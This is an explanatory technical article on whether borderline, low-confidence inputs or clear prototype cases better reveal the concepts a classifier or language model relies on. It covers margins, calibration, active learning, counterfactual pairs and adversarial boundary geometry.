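# Decision boundaries and low-confidence inputs as evidence of a model's concepts

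## What are decision boundaries, low-confidence inputs and concepts?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label a photograph "cat", "dog" or "truck", or a loan application "approve" or "reject". The model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one class to another, such as from "cat" to "dog". Researchers who want to know what a model relies on can study the inputs it classifies easily, or they can study inputs at the boundary to see what has to change before the answer does. In *Decision Potential Surface*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace boundary analysis back to the linear classifiers of 1958 and describe it as much less developed for language models.

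### Scores, boundaries and distances

A neural classifier first turns the input into a list of internal numbers, called a representation. A final layer turns the representation into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, in this case cat, and its confidence is that probability, 67%.

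*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs x at which the two logits are equal, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). Liang and colleagues add that no third class may score higher. Without this condition, the boundary between dog and truck would include inputs where both score 1 and cat scores 5, even though the tie doesn't affect the model's answer.

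The margin of an input is its distance from the decision boundary. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) define it as the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the answer. Nobody can compute this exactly for a deep network in general, so researchers look for the nearest input they can find with a different answer and measure its distance, which can be larger than the true margin but never smaller. The result also depends on how distance is measured. Paiton and colleagues use Euclidean length, while Ngnawé and colleagues mostly use the largest change to any single pixel value. One can also measure the margin along one chosen direction, for instance by only brightening the picture until the label changes.

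A model's confidence on an input is not a reliable measure of the input's distance from the decision boundary. For example, consider two models that each sort a number x into one of two classes, with a boundary at x = 0. The first has logits 50x and −50x. At x = 0.05 they are 2.5 and −2.5, a gap of 5, and the softmax gives a confidence of 99.3%. The second has logits 0.25x and −0.25x. At x = 1 the gap is only 0.5 and the confidence is 62%. The two models give the same answer to every input, but the first has much higher confidence at a twentieth of the distance from the boundary. The second model's logits are the first's divided by 200. Dividing all logits by a positive constant, which is called temperature scaling, changes the confidences but not the boundaries, because tied logits stay tied.

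*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) gives a general bound on how far an input must move before the answer can flip. For a flip, the gap between the top logit and some rival has to close, whether the top logit falls, the rival rises or both move. (Papers often call this gap the logit margin, though it is a difference between scores, not a distance between inputs.) Let L be the model's steepness, the most that the list of logits can move per unit of change in the input. A change of size ε then moves the logits by at most L·ε and closes at most √2·L·ε of the gap. If the gap is larger than that, no change of size ε can flip the answer. For the two toy models, the bound is exact and gives their true margins, 0.05 and 1. It is much less useful for a deep network, because L is very hard to compute and a large L makes the guaranteed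 distance tiny even when the confidence is high.

With more than two classes, a model can have low confidence in its top class even when that class is well ahead of the others. For example, it can give the top class 30% and seven others 10% each.

In real networks, confidence-like scores track distance to the boundary imperfectly. Ngnawé and colleagues studied 32 image classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes. For each one, they ranked test images by the gap between the top two logits and again by estimated distance to the boundary. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, and was at least 0.68 for all but two models. For a randomly chosen pair of images, the two rankings agree on which is closer to the boundary about 64% of the time in the worst model and about 92% in the best.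 *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the logit gap and robustness to attack, and treats this as confirmation that the gap captures proximity to the boundary. A correlation of that size accounts for a little under half of the variation, so it would be fairer to say that the gap partly captures proximity. The 32 classifiers are also a favourable sample. In ordinary networks, which small malicious changes easily fool, practically every image lies close to a boundary, and Ngnawé and colleagues caution that differences in margin may then mean little.

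### Why confidence falls

A model may have low confidence in an input simply because a decision boundary happens to pass near it, even if the input is an ordinary picture of a cat that any person would recognize without hesitation. Confidence can also fall because the input is ambiguous, so that informed people would disagree about it too. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a handwritten digit between a 1 and a 7. Or the input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model had no examples from which to learn the right answer.

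Researchers call uncertainty about ambiguous inputs aleatoric and uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs epistemic. As *JUCAL* (2026) explains, more examples of the same kind reduce epistemic uncertainty but don't remove the overlap between 1s and 7s that makes some digits ambiguous. A model can also have low confidence in an input for more than one reason. For example, a model that has learned that a smudged digit could be a 1 or a 7 will usually put it near the boundary between them.

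Softmax confidence responds fairly well to ambiguity but erratically to unfamiliarity. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on handwritten digits, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and tested them on pictures of clothing. They measured how evenly each network spread its probability over the classes. The spread was high for ambiguous digits. For clothing it could take any value, and different networks trained on the same data could give the same picture a low, middling or high spread.

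Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of ReLU networks, a very common family, tends to 100% as an input is scaled up in almost any direction. These networks compute functions made of flat pieces, and the scaled input eventually enters a last piece that extends to infinity, where the gap between the logits grows in proportion to the distance. The theorem does not carry over directly to images, because pixel values cannot grow without limit, but the clothing experiment shows a milder version of the effect in images. Someone who collects low-confidence inputs will find some that are ambiguous and some that are unfamiliar, but will miss the borderline inputs of a steep model.

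Low confidence also doesn't reliably identify the inputs people find hard. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image classifiers with the votes of human annotators. The annotators were divided on 6,435 of 10,000 small photographs, and all eight models agreed with each other on 78% of those. This figure overstates the mismatch, because a photograph counts as divided even if only one of about 51 annotators dissented. The correlations between model uncertainty and human disagreement are better evidence because they account for how much the annotators disagreed. Their absolute values were 0.24 to 0.35 for the photographs and 0.41 to 0.55 for a set of facial expressions. On another 255 photographs, every annotator agreed but the models did not. Singh and Pakrashi attribute the mismatch to training on a single label per image, which gives a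 model no information about whether annotators disagreed.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate: among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Calibration concerns averages over many inputs, so a perfectly calibrated model can still have its decision boundary in a strange place.

### Concepts, and the ones that matter to a decision

A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "striped" or "has a degree". For each concept, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, collect a set of examples that have the property and a set that do not, such as pictures with and without a stethoscope.

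To test whether a model represents a concept, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the model's internal activity. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe on a language model can score well by memorising individual words, which is why researchers also run it on random labels as a control. Even a sound probe establishes only that the information is present. It doesn't establish the stronger claim that the concept is decision-relevant, meaning that its presence or absence changes the model's output when other things are held fixed.

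Suppose a model predicts people's professions from photographs and tends to label pictures with lab coats "doctor". Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili note that this correlation doesn't show whether every picture classified as "doctor" contains a coat, or whether every coat leads to "doctor". It also doesn't show whether the model uses the coat at all. If the doctors in the photographs nearly always wear a stethoscope with the coat, a model that uses only the stethoscope will produce the same correlation. It will give the same answers as a model that uses only the coat on every picture that contains both items or neither, so no number of such pictures can distinguish the two models. Distinguishing them requires an intervention, such as removing the coat, leaving the stethoscope and everything else unchanged, and checking whether the label changes. An intervention can edit the input picture or change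 the model's internal activity by removing the part that carries the concept.

Whether a concept is decision-relevant can depend on the input, because the "other things held fixed" differ from one input to another. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili describe a diagnosis that requires symptoms A and B together, or C and D together. Adding A changes the diagnosis for a patient who has B but neither C nor D, but does nothing for a patient with D alone. An average over many inputs may hide this difference.

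Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show how much the information a network represents can differ from the information it uses. They trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match reduced accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random link. A probe alone would have made depth look important. Further interventions suggested that the depth information helps to compute where that link points, so calling it unused would be too strong. The networks had only two layers, and larger ones may behave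 differently.

When an intervention has no effect, the result is weak evidence unless the intervention has been shown to work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a language model's internal state towards a different answer. The researchers first tested the intervention at the place where the model writes its answer, and it changed none of 400 answers. Because the intervention failed this test, they drew no causal conclusion in either direction, which seems right.

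### What counts as a decision for a language model

An image classifier has a short list of classes. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its "decision" could mean several things.

A language model's smallest output is the next token. At each step the model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so the definitions above apply unchanged, and a boundary lies wherever two tokens tie for the highest logit. Liang and colleagues also define a boundary for whole replies, as the prompts at which two complete replies tie as the most probable. But for one model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and replies of up to 32,768 tokens, they count roughly 10 to the power of 169,790 decision regions, so anyone using the definition has to approximate it.

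If a model can answer a yes-or-no question in one token, the experimenter can compare the logits of "yes" and "no" and treat the model as a two-class classifier. This works only if the model's written answer matches the one its first token suggested. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that in models trained to follow instructions, first-token probabilities often don't match the written answer, especially where a refusal is likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that on a multiple-choice exam, one version of Google's Gemma scored 30.2% by its first token and 50.8% by its text, while a Mistral model scored 53.2% and 53.6%. These models are small and now old, and the mismatch varies between models, so experimenters need to check for it each time.

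No single token marks a refusal. A model may decline in many different wordings, or decline and then partly comply, so a person or a second model has to read the reply and label it. Because models usually choose tokens partly at random, the label can also differ from one run to the next. The natural measure of a model's confidence in refusing is therefore the share of repeated samples labeled as refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models of modest size, 20 times each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones, so the model's confidence in refusing was 50% by this measure, which a single run would not have shown.

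Such rates depend on the sampling temperature. Larsen pooled samples from four temperature settings, and for one Llama model the share of requests with changing labels rose from 5% at the lowest setting to 24% at the highest. Some of the changes also come from the labelling, since the two judge models gave the same label to only 89% of the replies they both judged.

The same counting works for open questions if we group answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence and found it well calibrated in base models, which have only learned to predict text. Instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, and so did letting the model reason step by step before it answered. *Large Language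 Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also reports a marked loss of calibration after such training. The stated probabilities of the chat models that most people use therefore need the most care. Even if a model gives the same reply 20 times out of 20, the prompt may still be close to a boundary, where a small change in wording would change the reply.

Researchers can use either clear cases or borderline inputs to look for the concepts that drive a model's decisions. Clear cases are inputs that the model classifies with high confidence. They include prototypes, which researchers pick because they are typical of a class or strongly activate an internal feature. Borderline inputs lie at or near the decision boundary, where a small change can flip the answer. Do borderline inputs show which concepts drive decisions better than clear cases do, and does the answer differ between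 image classifiers and language models?

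## Why might a borderline input say more than a clear one?

Suppose a bank uses a logistic model to decide on loans. The model adds up a weight for each of an applicant's features, and a total of z gives a probability of approval of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the decision boundary is at z = 0. A steady job adds 0.5 to the total. For an applicant who would otherwise be at the boundary, the job raises the probability of approval from 0.50 to 0.62. For an applicant whose total would otherwise be 4, it raises the probability from 0.982 to 0.989. The same weight changes the probability about 17 times as much at the boundary.

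The difference is greater for an auditor (someone who examines a model that others built) who sees only the bank's decisions. If an applicant has a logit of −0.25, the job turns a refusal into an approval. If the logit is 4, the job doesn't change the decision, and neither would losing any feature worth less than 4.

The same thing happens when an auditor has to estimate a probability by counting repeated samples, as with a language model's refusals. To have an 80% chance of detecting the job's effect in a test at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 250 samples with the job and 250 without at the boundary, but about 4,600 of each at a logit of 4.

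An auditor who sees the logits can measure the effect equally well near the boundary and far from it, because the logit rises by 0.5 in both places. Exact probabilities would work too, since ln(p/(1 − p)) turns a probability back into a logit. Rounding makes the estimate less reliable far from the boundary. With two decimals, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.62 give an estimated effect of 0.49, which is nearly right, but 0.98 and 0.99 give 0.70. At a logit of 8, both probabilities round to 1.00 and the effect disappears. In a linear model, then, the boundary is special only because the auditor is limited to labels, samples or probabilities taken at face value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap internal activity between two runs of a model, recommends logit differences over probabilities for a similar reason.

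### When the logits flatten too

Deep networks aren't linear, and their raw scores can also saturate, meaning they stop responding to changes in the input. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the example F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. F rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 its gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in x, is 0, even though x is responsible for the whole output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a smoother example, in which a feature moves the output by 0.993 in total but the gradient at the input is only 0.034.

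*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) tested Inception, an image classifier, for saturation by brightening photographs from black to their actual pixel values. The top class's score flattened for every image. Some of this flattening could come from the softmax, as in the loan model, but the function F flattens without a softmax.

*Integrated Decision Gradients* therefore argues for measuring a feature's importance where the model makes its decision. This has some merit even for an auditor who sees the logits. A perfectly flat stretch can't contain an ordinary decision boundary, because the gap between the top two logits has to change sign at the boundary. But the slope there may still be small, and saturation hides only the effects of small changes. Someone who starts from the clear case x = 2 and sets x to 0 will see the output fall from 1 to 0.

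### Finding a threshold with few questions

Borderline inputs also help an auditor locate the boundary. Suppose the bank sorts incomes into 1,024 bands and approves everyone from some band upward. The auditor can find that threshold by bisection, asking each time about a band in the middle of the remaining range. Each answer rules out half of the possible thresholds, so 10 questions leave only one, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024.

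Random questions do much worse. After ten of them, about 190 thresholds are still possible on average, unless the true one is near an end of the scale. To be certain, the auditor has to ask about both the highest band that the bank refuses and the lowest that it approves, which takes about 680 random draws on average, even without repeats. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives similar figures for a continuous scale from 0 to 1, where reaching an error of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 random examples or around 10 chosen ones.

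The first question in a bisection need not be borderline for the model. Band 512 is the case the auditor is least able to predict, but the model may refuse it very clearly. Only the later questions close in on the boundary.

Someone who knows a threshold can teach it with two examples. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) uses the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and a threshold at 9. If a learner is told that 8 is below the threshold and 9 is not, only one threshold fits. If the examples are 2 and 10 instead, eight thresholds fit. The teaching dimension of a rule is the smallest number of labelled examples that excludes every rival rule, and here it is 2. On a continuous scale, no finite set of examples excludes every rival, but the closer the two examples are to each other, the narrower the range of thresholds that still fit.

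Support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, also rely on borderline examples. They choose the boundary with the widest gap on either side, so the training examples nearest to it, called support vectors, fix its position, and deleting all the others would leave it unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that two examples can teach such a machine a linear boundary however far apart they are, as long as the boundary cuts the line between them in half at a right angle, because the machine always puts its boundary halfway. An auditor can't assume that a neural network does the same, so the distance between the two examples matters in an audit.

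### Where the savings disappear

Ten questions are enough in the income example because it has a single scale and a single threshold. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) explains why two features and a straight boundary can require many more. Applicants could lie along a curve in the plane of income and savings where a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. If the auditor may only ask about these applicants, the auditor can't tell from one refusal whether the line cuts off another applicant, and in the worst case has to ask about every one.

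If the auditor can also invent applicants, the number of questions again grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. Wang and Dughmi prove this for two features. For a rule that approves only a band of incomes, inventing applicants doesn't help, because the band can be so narrow that question after question misses it.

These are worst cases. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) proves an exponential saving for linear boundaries when the data follow one of a family of well-behaved distributions that includes the bell curve. But *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) cautions that savings this large typically appear only for fairly simple rules and favourable noise. A deep network's boundary is not simple in this sense, so we can't use the figure of 10 questions to estimate what a real audit would save.

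A very informative pair of examples can also be hard to find. Wang and Dughmi construct a family of rules in which two well-chosen examples always determine how a rule labels a given set of inputs. Yet the number of questions that any strategy needs to learn the rule grows as a power of the desired precision, not as its logarithm. The teaching dimension measures only how informative borderline examples are to someone who already has them.

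Two adjacent examples are enough to teach a boundary only if the learner knows which feature matters. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu analyse a learner who doesn't know this and picks at random among all the single-feature thresholds that fit the examples so far. Each example has several features with values between 0 and 1, and its label depends on whether the first feature exceeds 0.5. If there is only one feature, the best first pair of examples lies right at the boundary. With ten features, the best pair has first-feature values of about 0.94 and 0.06, and with a hundred, about 0.99 and 0.01.

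This is because the two examples also differ by chance on the irrelevant features, by a third of the scale on average, so thresholds on those features fit too. If the pair is very close together on the relevant feature, almost all the thresholds that fit are on irrelevant ones. A pair that is far apart leaves room for more thresholds on the relevant feature.

This is a good argument for starting with clear cases, but it depends on the two examples differing by chance in irrelevant features. If they agree on every irrelevant feature, no threshold on those features can separate them, and the best pair under Khan and colleagues' formula is again at the boundary. An auditor who can edit applications can make such a pair by changing only an applicant's income, but an auditor limited to existing applicants usually can't find one.

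### Pairing an input with its nearest opposite

Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, study how much contrastive examples help a learner. In each round of their model, the learner picks an input and receives its label and a second input, called the contrastive example. In the version most relevant here, this is the nearest input with the opposite label, which makes it an ideal counterfactual example. The learner knows how the example was chosen, so it can conclude that every closer input has the same label as the one it picked.

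For a threshold on one scale, contrastive examples reduce the number of queries from about log(1/ε) to 1, where ε is the acceptable error, because the nearest opposite example lies at the threshold. The reduction can be larger for an "and" rule, which approves an applicant who has all the features on some hidden list. With 100 yes-or-no features, finding the list takes 100 queries from labels alone but only one with contrastive examples. The learner asks about an applicant with none of the features, and the nearest applicant whom the rule approves has exactly those on the list.

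Much of this gain depends on getting the nearest example. Mansouri and colleagues consider a weaker source, which returns any opposite example within a radius the learner chooses. With this source, the number of queries needed to learn a threshold grows at the same rate as in bisection.

For some rules, seeing the nearest example with the opposite decision is almost useless. One such rule approves applicants who have an odd number of the features on a hidden list. Changing any one listed feature reverses the decision, so the examples the learner receives may all change the same feature and show nothing about the others. With m features in total, the learner needs at least m − 1 queries, compared with m from labels alone.

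The advantage also disappears if the "and" rule gains one more feature that reverses every decision, because the nearest opposite example then always differs in that feature. This seems to me a real worry about neural networks, where the feature that most easily reverses a decision may be something nobody would call a concept.

A search for the nearest opposite example may also miss it. *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this matters when the boundary is linear. If the search finds the exact nearest example, the line joining the two inputs meets the boundary at a right angle, so one pair gives the relative weights of all the features. For example, if income has three times the weight of savings, on comparable scales, the nearest opposite example changes income three times as much as savings. If the search misses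 the nearest point by a tenth of that point's distance from the original input, the direction of the line can be off by up to about 6 degrees.

Ravari and colleagues assume that the miss shrinks as the input gets closer to the boundary, so the learner can improve the pair by using each returned example as the next query. Suppose the miss is at most a quarter of the square of the input's distance from the boundary. A learner who starts at a distance of 1/2 is within 1/16 after one round, 1/1,024 after two and about one four-millionth after three. The number of queries grows only with log log(1/ε), which is more than the single query an exact pair needs but far fewer than labels alone require. This speed requires the miss to shrink faster than the distance. If the miss is always a fixed fraction of the distance, each query narrows the range for a threshold by a constant factor, much as in bisection.

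Random misses that are small only on average are more troublesome, because the final error is then usually small but occasionally very large. With several features, the learner cannot verify that the error is small.

### "Or" rules and "and" rules

Which borderline input an auditor examines can matter as much as how close it is to the boundary. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a high salary or a guarantor. If an applicant has both, the bank still approves when the auditor removes either one, so changing one feature at a time suggests that neither matters. An applicant with only a high salary is borderline, and the bank refuses them if the auditor removes it. But this applicant reveals only one of the two causes of approval, and the auditor needs an applicant with only a guarantor to find the other.

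Whether seeing the logits helps depends on how the model combines features. If the salary and the guarantor each add 6 to a starting total of −3, an applicant with both has a logit of 9, which falls to 3 when either is missing. But a model could also add 6 only once if either is present. An applicant with both and an applicant with just one would then have the same logit of 3 and the same confidence of 95%, although losing one feature would get only the second applicant refused. Removing both features at once from the first applicant, the clear case, would reveal the rule, but with 20 features there are 190 pairs to try, and more combinations if three features can stand in for one another.

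*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested this situation on images with two patches, either of which was enough for the model's full prediction. Extremal Perturbation, a method that looks for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, tended to highlight only one of them. Most other methods highlighted both, but that isn't always a sign of accuracy, since one of those methods also highlighted a patch with no effect on the output.

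When a rule joins two conditions with "and", a borderline pair can reveal one and miss the other. Suppose the bank approves citizens who earn at least 40,000. The auditor compares a citizen on 39,000, whom the bank refuses, with an otherwise identical citizen on 41,000, whom it approves. The pair shows that income matters and roughly where the threshold is, but it can't show that citizenship matters, because both applicants are citizens. More pairs like it would locate the threshold more precisely and still not reveal the citizenship condition. The auditor could find that condition by starting with a clear approval, such as a citizen on 90,000, and changing only the citizenship, because the bank would then refuse.

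The single query that revealed the "and" rule earlier avoids the problem because it starts from an applicant who meets none of the conditions. Similarly, the nearest approved applicant to a non-citizen earning 39,000 must differ in both income and citizenship.

*Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2017) describes which examples are enough to identify a rule from a broader family. These rules add up weights for yes-or-no features, approve above some total, and never count a feature against an applicant. Lozin and colleagues call an applicant extremal if the bank approves them but would refuse them if they lost any one feature, or refuses them but would approve them if they gained any one they lack. If every feature matters to the rule, the bank's decisions on the extremal applicants together distinguish it from every other threshold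 rule.

The applicants needed for the "or" rule are the one with only a salary, the one with only a guarantor and the one with neither. For the "and" rule, if we treat income as either high or low, they are the citizen with a high income, the citizen with a low income and the non-citizen with a high income. The clearest approval under the "or" rule and the clearest refusal under the "and" rule aren't needed.

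For these rules, borderline inputs hold all the information, but an auditor needs a varied set of them. Identifying a rule with n features takes at least n + 1 examples. With ten features there are 1,024 possible applicants, and between 11 and 462 of them are extremal, depending on the rule.

### What prototypes show

Even a complete map of the boundary doesn't show what a typical member of a class looks like. We can't tell from the bank's threshold of 40,000 whether most approved applicants earn 45,000 or 200,000, since two banks with the same rule can have very different customers. A prototype, such as an approved applicant with average features, does show this.

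Teaching what is typical also takes different examples from teaching a boundary. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner who has to estimate the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution over d features. The teacher needs d + 1 examples, arranged around the centre.

A pair of images on either side of the boundary between cats and dogs might differ in the muzzle or the ears. Fur never appears as a difference because both animals have it, but it is typical of cats, and the model may well need it to tell a cat from a truck. A researcher who looks at typical cats will see the fur. The examples with the highest confidence are not always suitable for this, since they may be extreme rather than typical. In the loan model, for example, if income has a positive weight, confidence in an approval keeps rising with income, far beyond what ordinary applicants earn.

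A prototype can't show that the model uses the fur, just as photographs of doctors in lab coats can't show that a model uses the coat, but it can suggest what to test. An auditor who notices that everyone the bank approves is a citizen has a reason to test whether changing an applicant's citizenship changes the decision. Borderline pairs among citizens wouldn't have given the auditor that reason, however many there were.

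## Does the nearest boundary point show a concept or only noise?

Researchers search for the boundary point nearest to a photograph by moving against the gradient of the gap between the top logit and a rival class's logit. DeepFool, a widely used search method, treats this gap as linear. If the gap is 3 and its gradient has length 60, a step of 3/60 = 0.05 against the gradient should close it. Deep networks aren't linear, so DeepFool recalculates the gradient after each step and repeats until the label changes. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, run three other search methods and keep the closest boundary point that any of them finds.

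For an ordinary image network, the search usually ends at an adversarial example, an image changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer. Paiton and colleagues measured how small this change can be on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their ordinary network had an accuracy of 95%. A change of length 0.1 in the direction of the nearest boundary point reduced this to 51%, and a change of length 0.25 reduced it to 2%. A change of length 0.25 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, which range from 0 to 1, alters each value by about 0.0045, or roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

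*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains a simple model that helps to explain why the search ends there. Suppose two classes differ in two independent features. A visible feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint texture averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The texture is the better predictor, because its averages lie two standard deviations from the midpoint, while the visible feature's averages lie only one. The best classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the visible feature and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for the texture. From an average member of the first class, the shortest route to the boundary lowers the texture by about 0.125 and the visible feature by about 0.003. The visible feature contributes a fifth of that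 member's score, but someone who looked only at the nearest boundary point would hardly notice that the classifier uses it.

### Small margins and the features a network uses

An invisible change can still be meaningful. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, argued that networks create boundaries only along features they use to tell the classes apart. They trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, in which one direction separated the two classes and the other 99 held random noise. The network classified the test data perfectly, and the median distance to the boundary along the separating direction was 2.50. When the search could use any combination of the other 99 directions, the median distance was 12.36. When the search could use only three random directions at right angles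 to the separating one, the median was 102.0.

The network therefore responded slightly to the noise, but much less than to the feature. The choice of search directions also mattered. Three random directions that overlapped slightly with the separating one gave a median margin of 27.90, so someone who searches along poorly chosen directions may be unable to tell the features the network uses from those it doesn't.

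Nobody knows in advance which features matter in photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split images into frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail from one pixel to the next. Networks trained on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. To check that the data caused this pattern, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The small margins largely moved to the high frequencies, which now held the useful information.

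On CIFAR-10, margins were fairly similar at all frequencies, which suggested that the network also used fine detail. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this by removing the upper half of the frequencies in each direction from the training images. A network trained on these slightly blurred images had very large margins at high frequencies, and its accuracy on the original photographs was only about 3 percentage points lower. The ordinary network classified just 27% of the blurred images correctly, so it depended on detail that the task barely required.

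These experiments are good evidence that small margins point to features the network uses, because the researchers changed the data and the boundary changed in response. But a "feature" here is any pattern that helps separate the classes, and some of these patterns, such as a band of high frequencies, aren't concepts a person would name. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, comes somewhat closer to concepts by changing only a few pixels. The positions of these pixels tended to match the meaningful parts of the picture. This suggests where the network is sensitive, but not which property of that part matters.

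A large margin along a feature shows only that the network relies on something else, as with the network that uses the stethoscope and not the coat. The feature may still be informative. In another artificial dataset, either of two features was enough to classify every example. One was small but separated the classes with a single straight cut, and the other was large but needed an alternating pattern of cuts. The network almost ignored the small feature when its size was below 0.2, but suddenly switched to using it alone when its size was above 0.5.

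### Beyond the nearest point

Paiton and colleagues looked for boundary points in many directions around each image. Their search minimises a weighted sum of the length of the change and the reciprocal of the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is). The changed image must receive a different label, and its pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. After finding the nearest boundary point, they looked for the next nearest, with each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. They found 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class.

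The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, with most of the growth in the first few. In the ordinary network, a change of length 0.25 along the tenth direction still reduced accuracy to about 10%. Paiton and colleagues also tried random mixtures of the directions, and the boundary was usually close along those too. They left out mixtures that reached the boundary only at impossible pixel values. The results contradict the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets or on sharp spikes of the boundary. They also make the nearest point seem a rather arbitrary explanation, since many quite different changes that reach the boundary are almost as short.

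They also measured curvature, which is how sharply the boundary bends in each direction. At every point they examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Boundaries between an image and its adversarial examples curved more than boundaries between two ordinary test images. Where a boundary curves strongly, the direction that crosses it most directly changes over a short distance, so a finding at one point may not hold at a nearby one.

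Adversarial training changed this geometry. Developers alter each training image to fool the network as badly as possible within a set distance, here 0.5, and train the network to give the altered image the correct label. This "robust" network had flatter boundaries, and a change of length 0.25 along the first direction left its accuracy at 80%, compared with 2% for the ordinary network. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the choice between two network designs did.

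The changes became visible at about the 20th direction in the robust network and only beyond the 50th in the ordinary one. Some of the robust network's changes looked meaningful. For example, ships that it reclassified as cars gained elements that looked like wheels. But even in the robust network, the nearest boundary point, which is the one most methods report, usually showed no visible change. A change's length also didn't reliably predict how visible it was. One ship could pass for a car at first glance after a change of length 1.12, while a horse was still clearly a horse after a change of length 1.2.

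Adversarial training didn't make the classes across the boundary more sensible. In the main pair of networks, it spread the nearby classes more evenly for eight of the ten starting classes, which Paiton and colleagues interpret as a weaker match between closeness and meaning. In a larger pair, the spread increased for only six. A robust network may thus need a more recognisable change to cross the boundary but have less natural neighbours, so the nearest class is weak evidence of which concepts the network treats as similar.

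### The direction of the boundary as an explanation

A researcher can look at the boundary's normal vector, the direction at right angles to the boundary, instead of the altered image. In a linear model such as the bank's, the normal vector is the list of weights, so it describes the decision completely. It also equals the gradient at every input, so the researcher can find it without locating a boundary point.

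A ReLU network is linear only within small regions. Its gradient at a photograph is perpendicular to the boundary the network would have if the linear function in that region applied everywhere, which may not be a real boundary. Wang and colleagues show that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, then the gradient at the image differs from the normal at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the distance between them. Robust training increases that distance, so it can tighten the bound only if it reduces λ by a larger factor. Their measurements suggest that it does. For ImageNet networks, the average difference between the two vectors was 8.48 in an ordinary network and 0.41 in a robust one.

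Smaller gradients may explain part of this fall. If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to ε, the largest effect on a nearly linear score is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Training against this attacker penalises that sum, and such penalties tend to push many entries towards zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) develops this argument mathematically and reports experiments in which adversarial training lowers the sum. The near-zero entries are another reason why pictures of a robust network's gradient look cleaner, with a few bright areas instead of scattered dots.

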